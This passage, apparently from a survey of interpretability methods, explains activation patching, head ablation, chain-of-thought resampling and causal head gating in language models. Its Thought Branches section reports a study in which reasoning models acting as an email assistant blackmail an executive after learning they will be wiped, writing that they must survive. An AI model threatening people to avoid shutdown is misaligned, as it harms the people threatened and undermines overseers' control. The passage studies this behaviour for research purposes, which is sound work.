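| Whether to add a premise after "Use A" | Rule 1 requires C instead of A, and rule 5 requires A and G | "with" | a comma | Read rule condition, match rule condition |
| Which rule to use | Rule 1 requires C instead of A | 1 | 3 | Read rule, select rule |
| Which premise to use after deriving D | The solved examples search in a different order | D | G | Read search method, apply search method |

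In the first row, fact A has to change in both the problem and the list of known facts, or the two would contradict each other. So the reasoning written so far isn't always identical in the two runs. In the last row, the problem stays the same and the solved examples change. One set follows up each new fact at once (depth-first search), while the other returns to older facts first (breadth-first search).

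The third row isolates its step less well than the others. Once rule 1 requires C, fact A is no longer useful, so the corrupted reasoning has to use G with rule 3. The example that Nguyen and colleagues print also changes both the premise and the rule number. A head that carries only information about the chosen premise could therefore score highly for rule selection.

### Scoring each head

Take the first row, with both prompts ending at "Use". Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.70 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, replaces one head's output at the changed tokens with its clean output, and finds that the probability of A rises to 0.25. That head has an indirect effect of 0.20 on this pair. Averaging over all N pairs gives the average indirect effect:

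$$\text{AIE}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P(t_i \mid \text{corrupted}_i,\ h\ \text{patched}) - P(t_i \mid \text{corrupted}_i)\right]$$

Here h is the head and tᵢ is the token that is correct in the clean version of pair i. The procedure is a form of denoising.

The researchers patched each head at the changed tokens and at the last token before the choice. They assigned a "read" role, such as reading the fact, to heads with a large effect at the changed tokens, and a decision role, such as selecting the premise, to heads with a large effect at the last token. These names are interpretations of where a patch worked, and the scores don't independently show that a head "reads" or "matches" anything.

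In all four models, the reading heads were mostly in earlier layers than the decision heads. This is partly a result of the method, because a head's output at an early token can affect the prediction only if a later layer carries it to the end of the text. Heads in the final layer can therefore never score as reading heads. The order among the decision heads is more informative, because the researchers patched all of them at the same position, the token before the choice. From earlier to later layers, these heads matched rule conditions, applied the search method, selected premises and rules, and decided whether to stop adding premises.

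Rule selection depended on very few heads. A single head in Llama had an average effect of more than 0.30, and the highest scores in the Qwen models were above 0.12. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because the premise is already in the text when the model chooses a rule, which makes the choice simpler.

These scores share some weaknesses with other patching measures. Because they are based on probability, they can miss heads that push against the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda found. A head that works only together with another, as in the "and" circuit, may show no effect when patched alone. The algorithm that builds the pairs checks only that the two prompts have the same structure, not that the model makes the right choice in the clean one. On similar problems, Qwen3 8B got about 65% of steps right and Llama about 50%, so in some pairs there may have been little correct behavior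 for patching to restore.

### Removing the heads

To check whether the models need these heads, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero at every token, in both the prompt and the generated text. They used the top five heads for each role, or the top eight in Phi-4. The reading and decision heads for one choice made up about 1% of all heads, and those for the first three choices in the table made up about 3% combined. For comparison, the researchers removed a random 3% of heads and averaged three such runs.

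On the letter problems, removing the heads for one choice did more damage than removing three times as many random heads. Removing the heads for all three choices brought the share of correct steps close to zero in every model.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same trend on two established deduction tests, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. With all three sets of heads removed, Phi-4 scored 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. Both scores are no better than guessing. The researchers report that the models kept the format of the reasoning but lost its substance. The prompts for both tests used the same symbolic notation as the letter problems, so the heads matter for new problems in a familiar format, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter for deductions in ordinary prose.

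The researchers also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing the heads for one choice hurt about as much as removing random heads, but removing all three sets hurt substantially more. This is at odds with the paper's introduction, which describes the loss on general knowledge as slight. The researchers conclude that knowledge questions also use the deduction heads. But these heads may instead do something more general that both deductions and multiple-choice questions need, such as finding the relevant words earlier in a prompt. Ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, particularly when heads are removed at every token after patching identified them at only a few.

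### From a run with reasoning to a run without it

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* uses a much broader contrast. The clean run contains written reasoning and the corrupted run goes straight to the answer, so the two runs differ in every step at once. The researchers argue that altering a number or an operation inside the reasoning might disturb the reasoning mechanism, not just the information it works on.

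They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 32 short arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset. Each prompt began with one solved example, which showed its working in the clean run and gave only the answer in the corrupted run. The corrupted run also usually used a different example, so the prompts differed in more than the presence of reasoning.

The patches go in just after the words "The answer is", which appear in both runs even though the runs differ in length. This aligns the runs at the point where the model answers, but it doesn't align the reasoning steps, because the run without reasoning has none.

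Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so the researchers chose the three best heads for each part of speech, merged the lists, and patched all of those heads together, about 12 per problem.

They scored the result in two ways. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far the patched prediction P is from the prediction Q of the run with reasoning:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

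KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Comparing each prediction with the average of the two, M, keeps the result between 0, for identical predictions, and about 0.693. The margin recovery ratio uses only the right answer's margin, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of its strongest competitor. The ratio is the share of the difference in margin between the two runs that the patch recovers. This is the recovery formula from the John and Mary task, with the strongest competitor in place of "John".

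The researchers ran two controls, one using activations from the model's reasoning on a different problem and the other using random numbers. In both, they ranked the heads and chose the best by the same process.

| Source of the inserted activations | Mean JSD (lower is closer) | Mean margin recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.3865 | 0 |
| Reasoning on the same problem | 0.2415 | 0.1780 |
| Reasoning on a different problem | 0.2594 | 0.0962 |
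| Random numbers | 0.4018 | −0.0032 |

Patching in random activations didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance. This is a fairly weak control, though, because random activations may not resemble anything the model produces. Activations from reasoning on a different problem are a stricter control, and patching them in produced 88% of the reduction in JSD and 54% of the margin recovery. Most of the shift in the overall prediction therefore doesn't depend on the numbers or the solution of the problem at hand.

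In one case, the model was asked how many pages of homework Rachel has if she has 9 pages of maths and 11 of reading. Inserting activations from the model's correct reasoning on that problem lowered the probability of the correct first token from 27.7% to 21.9%. Inserting activations from its reasoning on an unrelated subtraction problem, which it had got wrong, raised the probability to 55.2%. A single case proves little, but the second patch can't have worked by carrying over the solution.

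The researchers interpret the transfer as a reusable signal that supports reasoning. It could equally include simpler signals, such as the format of an answer that comes after written-out steps, and the patching scores can't distinguish these explanations. The clean run is also an imperfect target because the model solved only 21 of the 32 problems with reasoning. On the other 11, moving closer to the clean run can bring the model closer to a wrong answer.

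### What 32 problems can support

The same study then removed the selected heads by zero ablation. The model attempted each problem as a bare equation (such as 28 − 15), as a word problem with no working, and as a word problem with reasoning. The table shows how many of the 32 problems it solved, so a lower number means removing the heads did more damage.

| Heads removed | Bare equation | Answer only | With reasoning |
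|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected with same-problem activations, by JSD | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Selected with same-problem activations, by margin | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Selected with random activations, by JSD | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Selected with random activations, by margin | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

On bare equations with selection by JSD, the model's accuracy was 9.38% after removal of the heads selected by the main method and 18.75% after removal of those selected by the random-activation control. This favours the main method, because removing its heads did more damage. But the difference is only three problems, and the control did more damage in two of the other comparisons. On equations with selection by margin, the model solved two problems after removal of the control heads and three after removal of the main method's heads. With no working and selection by JSD,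 it solved two after removal of the control heads and four after removal of the main method's.

The difference is clearest in the runs with reasoning, where the model solved no problems without the JSD-selected heads and 12 without the same number of randomly chosen heads. If the two sets mattered equally, each of those 12 problems would be as likely to be solved without one set as without the other. The chance that all 12 would be solved with the same set missing is about 1 in 2,000.

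The comparison with the random-activation control provides much weaker evidence. The model solved four problems without the control heads and none without the main set. By the same reasoning, all four would fall on the same side by chance one time in eight. Selection by margin gave a larger gap of nine to two, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the two problems were among the nine, which the totals don't show.

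The random-activation control is demanding here because, as the researchers point out, it can favour heads that are especially sensitive to disturbance. One piece of evidence favours the main method, which selected heads more consistently across the 32 problems. By JSD, it selected 94 different heads, compared with 175 for the control.

The results on the 32 problems therefore support the claim that removing the selected heads disrupts this model's written reasoning more than removing random heads does. They don't reliably distinguish the selected heads from heads that are merely sensitive, and they aren't enough to rank methods whose scores differ by two or three problems.

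The outputs suggest that the heads' role isn't limited to reasoning. On a problem about floor tiles, the model without the selected heads repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" and never reached an answer. On another, it mixed the solved example into the new problem and tried to divide 24 planks among six friends. It also gave 28 as the answer to 28 − 15. The researchers therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning and don't claim to have found a circuit that performs it.

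### Choosing the next step

Patching a single step explains a choice only after the researcher has selected that choice and supplied the text leading up to it. In ordinary reasoning, the model also has to choose between making a deduction, checking an earlier result and trying another approach.

Nguyen and colleagues partly address this in their search-order experiment, where they look for heads that choose between two valid premises. But the solved examples dictate the order, so the model follows a method rather than devising one. They also left the search heads out of their ablation tests, so patching is the only evidence that these heads matter. The supplied reasoning is also always correct, whereas a model that gets only half of its steps right would often depart from it when writing its own. These experiments don't show how the model would continue after a mistake.

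### From separate steps to a whole deduction

A collection of circuits for single steps isn't yet an account of a deduction. To find out how the circuits are connected, Nguyen and colleagues used path patching on pairs of their highest-scoring heads:

1. They ran the clean prompt with the earlier head's output corrupted, and recorded how this changed the later head's output.
2. They inserted only that changed output into a second clean run.
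3. They measured the change in the probability of the right token.

The other heads are free to respond in the first run, so the influence may pass through heads in between.

The circuits shared some heads. In Llama, three heads in layers 10 and 11 read facts, rules and rule conditions, and one head in layer 17 took part in several decisions. In the Qwen models, the overlap was mostly among decision heads. The shared heads could coordinate the steps, or they could be general-purpose heads that any task with a long prompt would use. The second explanation would fit the losses on MMLU.

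The ablation results don't settle whether the circuits are complete, because they show only that the models fail without these heads. The reverse test would keep the identified heads, replace the outputs of all the others with corrupted or average ones, and check whether the model could still finish a deduction. The test would probably have to include the MLP layers, which the study left out. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a case in which MLP neurons in later layers represented the current state of a problem and changed with each new step, and a search limited to attention heads would miss them.

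A model may also reach its answer by more than one route. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B on deductions about invented categories. They found several parallel pathways, some taking the answer from the original question and others from the reasoning the model had already written. Around the middle layers, the activations shifted from mostly reflecting associations from training to mostly reflecting the content of the prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the pathways as a shortcut and a step-by-step procedure that run at the same time and meet in the later layers.

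Nguyen and colleagues changed a fact in both the problem and the list of known facts, which can't separate such routes. Changing only one of them might, although the corrupted prompt would then contradict itself. With parallel routes, a step can also have a real circuit and still not affect the final answer. To check this, researchers have to let the model continue past the step, for example by resampling a sentence of its reasoning and comparing the answers that follow.

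## Resampling sentences in a written chain of thought

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can also generate alternative text to compare with the original. A researcher cuts the reasoning just before a sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and records the final answers. Each continuation, from the cut to the final answer, is called a rollout, and rollouts from the same point differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The researcher then repeats the process, cutting just after the sentence instead. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, the sentence affects the answer.

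Resampling requires only that the researcher can sort the final answers into categories. It doesn't need an altered prompt, matching token positions or a one-token answer. Unlike patching inside a single step, it also lets the model react to the change, including by correcting it.

### From forced answers to counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed their measure in three stages. In one example, a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model counts five digits, multiplies by four and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads it to 19.

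The simplest measure forces an early answer. The researchers stopped the model after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and collected 100 answers. They compared the answers from before and after each sentence. This measure misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has to answer before it has done the conversion. It gives the most weight to calculations, even when an earlier plan had already determined that the model would do them.

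The next measure, resampling importance, compares the final answers of complete rollouts. The researchers generated 100 rollouts starting just before the sentence and 100 starting just after it.

Some of the new rollouts begin with a sentence that means the same as the one removed. At sentence 13, for example, one of the replacements also proposed converting to decimal, and it also led to the right answer. Such a rollout shows little about what happens without the idea. The final measure, counterfactual importance, therefore discards replacements that are too similar to the original:

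$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big] = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

S is the original sentence and T is its replacement. A and A′ are the final answers with S kept and with S replaced. In the sum, p(a) and p′(a) are the shares of the corresponding rollouts that end in answer a. A small network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the data.

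Suppose 80% of rollouts are right with the sentence kept. Without it, 60 of 100 rollouts begin with a paraphrase and are also right 80% of the time, while the other 40 begin with something different and are right 50% of the time. Using only those 40 gives:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = -0.235 + 0.458 \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. With all 100 rollouts, the split is 68 to 32 and the KL divergence is only 0.04 nats, because including the paraphrases masks most of the effect.

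The score has no direction, so a sentence that lowers accuracy from 50% to 20% also scores 0.22. It also isn't proportional to the change in percentage points. If accuracy is 99% with the sentence and 80% without it, the score is 0.43, although the change is 19 points rather than 30. KL divergence can't be negative, so chance differences always look like a small effect. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, chance alone gives about 0.01 nats on average. Replaying the same random draws in both sets could remove some of this noise.

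Discarding paraphrases makes the estimate noisier because fewer rollouts remain. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when too few replacements differ from the original, for instance fewer than ten. This is most likely to happen with sentences the model almost always writes, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to remove.

### Which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. From 1,000 problems in the MATH dataset, they chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. The researchers left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

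GPT-4o labeled each sentence by its function. Sentences that stated a plan or managed uncertainty, for example by expressing doubt or going back to an earlier step, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The pattern was similar in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

Ten problems is a small sample, and it included only problems that the model sometimes gets wrong. This restriction is hard to avoid, because every sentence scores zero if every rollout gives the same answer.

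Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a similar method on many more solutions. They took 180 maths problems and three sizes of Qwen3, with ten solutions per problem and 50 rollouts per step. Their measure is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{step kept}) - P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{step resampled})$$

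Advantage shows whether a step makes the answer more or less likely, but it doesn't discard paraphrases. The advantage results support the finding on uncertainty. In correct solutions by the smallest model in its reasoning mode, steps that managed uncertainty were among the most likely to have a large effect, but so were calculations. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may make more arithmetic mistakes, which would make correct calculations matter more. The low importance of calculations in *Thought Anchors* may therefore not apply to other models.

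Steps with a large effect were rare. In two steps of one solution, the model considered whether there was an earlier mistake. One step had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The other, in which the model found a sign error, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text were poor at picking out the steps that mattered. A sentence's type is therefore not a good substitute for resampling it.

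Du and colleagues also found that testing every step separately gives many false positives. If none of a solution's 300 steps matters, a test with a 5% false positive rate will still flag about 15 of them. They instead looked for points where the probability jumped and then stayed at its new level.

Reasoning can be useful even when no single step stands out. With reasoning mode on, rollouts from every step were more likely than not to end correctly in 61% of the smallest model's solutions, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each rollout still includes the reasoning that follows, so the result shows that the model could reliably reach the answer by reasoning, and doesn't show whether it could have skipped the reasoning.

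### When a deleted idea comes back

Counterfactual importance checks only whether the replacement sentence differs from the original. The model may bring the same idea back later in the text. Removing the original sentence will then seem to have no effect because, as in the "or" circuit, the idea in either place is enough.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by deleting the idea repeatedly:

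1. Cut the text before the sentence and generate a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the one removed.
3. If it is similar enough to count as the same idea, cut there and generate again.
4. Stop when the idea no longer appears, or after a set number of attempts.

The number of times the idea returns is its resilience. The researchers then calculate counterfactual++ importance, which uses the same KL formula but keeps only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

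$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive plans to wipe it within minutes and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to reveal the affair. The researchers took 20 such responses from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

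In its reasoning, the model often wrote that it had to survive, which looks like a motive for the blackmail. These sentences had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four resampling attempts, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. The original counterfactual measure had shown little difference between the categories.

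The high score for plans is partly an artifact of the measure. A rollout that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever caused the model to leave the plan out. Keeping only those rollouts selects on something that happens after the cut and is closely tied to the outcome. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, because a model can blackmail someone without writing that it wants to survive. The models resorted to blackmail about as often when statements of that kind were absent.

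The experiment tests written statements of self-preservation, not the motive itself. The model can still read in the prompt that it is about to be wiped, and this could influence its plan without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues say their evidence on this is not definitive.

### Resampled edits and handwritten ones

Researchers often edit a model's reasoning by hand, for instance by inserting "But I'm not sure" and checking whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, meaning the model probably would not have written it at that point. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many next sentences from the model and keep those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or concern about ethics.

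Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written elsewhere mostly had little effect on the outcome in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing.

The researchers also looked at the text just around each edit to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan.

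| Scenario | Edit | Ignored | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Maths problems | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Maths problems | Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

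In the blackmail scenario, handwritten and resampled edits changed the immediate plan about equally often, so the difference in outcomes must come mainly from which changes the model made or how long they lasted. In maths, the model ignored resampled edits far more often than handwritten ones, although resampled edits had a slightly higher average effect on a five-point scale. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context.

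The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a sentence being natural for the model, because a resampled sentence can also be more specific than a handwritten one. "However, that's speculative", written just after a particular idea, is a clearer objection than a general "Actually, I'm not sure about this". Part of the advantage of resampling may come from this specificity. Still, for decisions like these, a handwritten edit that doesn't change the outcome is weak evidence that the reasoning has no influence.

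### Contradicting a step

This affects the interpretation of Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, which uses edits that deliberately contradict the original reasoning. Another model rewrites a step by flipping its logic, reversing a fact, negating a premise or swapping cause and effect. The model under test then continues from the altered step, and a judge rates how similar the new answer a* is to the original answer a:

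$$\phi = 1 - \text{similarity}(a, a^*)$$

A score near 0 means that the answer stayed the same. If this happens after a strong enough contradiction, Khanzadeh counts it as a violation of faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning doesn't cause the answer.

The experiments used GPT-4o and flipped the logic of the first step. The reported violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for maths. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the final answer barely changed.

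The numbers are hard to rely on. The paper describes a dataset of 500 questions but reports an overall rate of 76.7% from 30 reasoning texts. The rates by subject can't all come from those 30, since a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 texts and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12, for a total of at least 35.

Khanzadeh's interpretation also has a problem. Khanzadeh reports that the model often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original position, and treats this as evidence that the reasoning doesn't determine the answer. But if the model corrects a false premise in its written reasoning and then answers correctly, the correction may have produced the answer. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the correction as well, as the resilience procedure does. The lower rate in maths fits this explanation, since a model can recognise a false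 claim about the climate from memory but has to redo a calculation to find an error in it.

### Sufficient and necessary steps

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define for written reasoning what denoising and noising test for activations. Their definitions build on Judea Pearl's work on causality:

- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting a chain of reasoning would turn a wrong answer into the right one.
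- The probability of necessity is the chance that a right answer would become wrong if one step were replaced and the model rewrote everything after it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the answer is right with the original chain and wrong with the altered one.

In practice, Yu and colleagues treat sufficiency as yes or no. If the original chain gives the right answer, they replace one step, generate k continuations that avoid the content of the original, and have another model judge each one:

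$$\text{PNS} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i$$

Vᵢ is the judge's score for continuation i, which is high if the continuation is coherent and correct. If PNS is below a threshold, they delete the step.

PNS can differ greatly from counterfactual importance. If half of all continuations from a certain point fail whether or not the model writes the next sentence, that sentence's counterfactual importance is zero. But if the judge looks only at the final answer, its PNS is 0.5, the same as in the earlier example where the sentence raised accuracy from 50% to 80%. This is because Yu and colleagues compare the altered continuations with the original chain, which they already know is right, rather than with other continuations that keep the step. On a hard problem, PNS can therefore be high for every step.

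The measure is better suited to the researchers' practical aim of shortening reasoning. In one test on primary-school maths problems, pruning reduced the average solution from 114 tokens to 27, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On harder competition problems, it removed only about 2% of the tokens. The accuracy gains are weak evidence of how the method would do on new problems, because the pruning procedure uses the right answer.

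A better test is whether models learn from the shortened solutions. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,229 of them. On 500 MATH problems, its solutions fell from 77 steps to 33, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training on the unpruned versions instead gave 55 steps and 81.6% accuracy. The difference of 17 problems could be due to chance, or some of the deleted steps may have been useful.

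### Moving reasoning from one prompt to another

A researcher who has two prompts can also use resampling to compare them, by moving text between the two runs instead of activations. Macar and colleagues liken this to activation patching. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

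They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, and generated 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change. The researchers conclude that the hint nudges many small choices along the way. For example, across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

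Some of this rise would occur even if the reasoning had been written without a hint, because the researchers chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and the more of it the model receives, the more likely it is to reach the same conclusion. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison. The experiment does show that text written under the hint's influence can carry that influence into a prompt that doesn't contain the hint.

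*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar test on decisions. The study made 396 pairs, each combining the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another in which the model had chosen a different action. When the model had to act immediately, it gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. This was true even with only the first 10% of the reasoning, which makes it less likely that the model was just copying a stated decision.

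### What the rollouts cost

One set of rollouts at each sentence boundary is enough, because the rollouts that keep sentence 12 also resample sentence 13. A 144-sentence solution with 100 rollouts at each boundary still needs about 14,400 rollouts. If the average rollout covers half of a 4,200-token solution, the model writes about 30 million tokens to analyse one solution.

A solution twice as long has about twice as many sentences, and each rollout is about twice as long, so resampling every sentence takes about four times as many tokens. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) reports the same quadratic growth for resampling at every token, which would take nearly 900 million tokens for a 4,200-token solution. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) reduces the number of tokens needed by resampling only at regular intervals. With a cut every 200 tokens, the same solution needs about 2,200 rollouts, but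 an effect can be traced only to a stretch of several sentences.

To study how a model reasons in general, researchers can spread the rollouts across many texts. Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3 8B decides whether to interview a job candidate, using eight CVs with names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each version, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per CV. They averaged the change in the probability of "yes" over each cluster. On some CVs, for example, sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of "yes" by several percentage points. Sentences that were more common for one group of candidates also tended to shift the decision toward the known bias, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

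In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use no rollouts. They delete one sentence at a time, feed the rest of the original text through the model, and measure how much less likely each later sentence becomes. This takes about one pass through the model per sentence, but it measures how much the existing text depends on a sentence, not what the model would have written without it. If the conversion to decimal is still in the text, deleting the proposal to convert may have little effect on the answer's likelihood.

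Limiting the length of rollouts also saves money, but it can create false effects. A cut near the end leaves less to write, so more rollouts finish within the limit, even if the earlier reasoning didn't help. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this on 89 maths problems with two small models. As a control, the models started again from scratch with the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model still showed a point where the reasoning so far had become more useful than starting again.

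In all nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly, continuing the existing reasoning worked better than restarting. But in most cases a restart with more tokens also succeeded, so the existing reasoning mainly reduced the number of tokens still needed. Comparing rollouts from just before and just after a sentence is less vulnerable to this problem than measuring a gradual rise over many sentences, because the two sets of rollouts have almost the same amount of text left to generate.

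### From a sentence to the attention heads

Resampling changes only the text, so it can show that sentence 13 changes the answer but not which heads or layers are responsible. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared their results with two measures based on attention.

They first looked for receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences used for planning, managing uncertainty or checking earlier work, and little to calculations. Resampling a sentence tended to affect later sentences more when the sentence received more of this attention. The correlation averaged only 0.22 but was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions.

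Attention alone doesn't show that a head matters, so the researchers also removed heads and tested the model on a separate set of problems. With all 1,920 heads, it solved 64.1% of them. With 512 heads removed, it solved 27.7% when those were the strongest receiver heads and 37.3% when they were mostly random heads from the same layers. With 256 removed, it solved 48.8% and 52.7% respectively, too close to tell apart. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, but the difference was clear only after the researchers removed over a quarter of the heads.

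The other measure blocks all attention from later tokens to one sentence while the model reads the original text. The researchers recorded how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. In the base-16 problem, blocking the sentence where the model first questioned the answer of 20 strongly affected its predictions for the later sentence where it arrived at 19 and the one where it explained the difference.

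These effects correlated weakly with how much more often each later sentence appeared in rollouts when the earlier one was kept. The average correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This is unsurprising because blocking attention measures direct influence, while rollouts also include influence through the sentences in between. Blocking a whole sentence may also put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. And because the block applies to every head in every layer at once, it can't show which heads carry the information.

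## Switching attention heads off without a second prompt

Without building a second prompt, a researcher can find out which attention heads a behaviour depends on by switching some off and seeing what the model can no longer do.

### What replaces a head's output

Ablating an attention head always replaces its output with something, even if only zeros, and the choice of replacement determines what the experiment measures.

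| Ablation | Replacement | What the researcher needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Only the prompt | Does the model need this head to write anything at all? |
| Mean | The head's average output over many inputs | A set of inputs to average over | Does the model need the part of the output that varies between inputs? |
| Resample | The head's output on another input, chosen at random | Other inputs with comparable token positions | Does the model need the output that belongs to this input? |
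| Optimal | The fixed value that does the least damage | A set of inputs, a measure of error and a training run | How much damage remains with the best fixed replacement? |

Suppose a head writes a single number, 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the error is the squared difference between the replacement and the original number. Zero ablation replaces both numbers with 0, for an average error of (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Mean ablation replaces both with 5, for an error of 1. Resample ablation matches the original half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, for an average error of 2. So 25 of the 26 units of error under zero ablation come from removing the constant part of the output, which carries no information about the input. Later layers may still depend on that constant, so removing it can do damage that has little to do with the task.

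Optimal ablation searches for the replacement a* that gives the lowest average error:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{error}(x;\ \text{head output} = a)\big]$$

In the example, a* is 5, the same as the mean. In a real model the two can differ, because later layers are nonlinear. Zero and the mean are both fixed values, so on the data used for the search, optimal ablation can't do more damage on average than replacing the head's output with either one. This makes it a cautious estimate of how much a head matters.

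Resample ablation is the closest to patching because it uses a real activation from another run, but the two inputs needn't be matched. It still requires other inputs with comparable token positions, and positions are rarely comparable across poems. Mean ablation has the same problem unless the researcher also averages over positions. Only zero ablation works with a single prompt, and the researcher still needs a way to score the output.

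### A learned gate on every head

Switching off one head at a time can miss heads that work together, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have far too many combinations to test. *Causal Head Gating* instead learns gates for all the heads at once, multiplying each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, a gate of 0 is the same as zero ablation, and values in between weaken the head. The model's weights stay fixed, so training adjusts only one number per head and takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

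The training data are prompts x with target texts y. If G is the full set of gates, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{\text{heads}} \sigma^{-1}(G_h), \qquad \sigma^{-1}(G_h) = \ln\frac{G_h}{1-G_h}$$

The first term is lower when the gated model gives the target text a higher probability. Reducing it raises the gates of heads that help and lowers the gates of heads that hurt. But this doesn't move the gate of a head that doesn't affect that probability, so that gate could end near 1 just because it started there.

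The second term, the regularisation term, deals with this problem by pushing every gate towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if λ is negative. The researchers keep this term small enough that the first term still dominates. They train the gates with λ at zero, then train two further versions from those gates, G⁺ with a positive λ and G⁻ with a negative one. A head that matters ends up with a similar gate value in both versions, while the gate of a head that doesn't matter ends up near 1 in G⁺ and near 0 in G⁻.

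For example, three heads might end up with these gates and scores:

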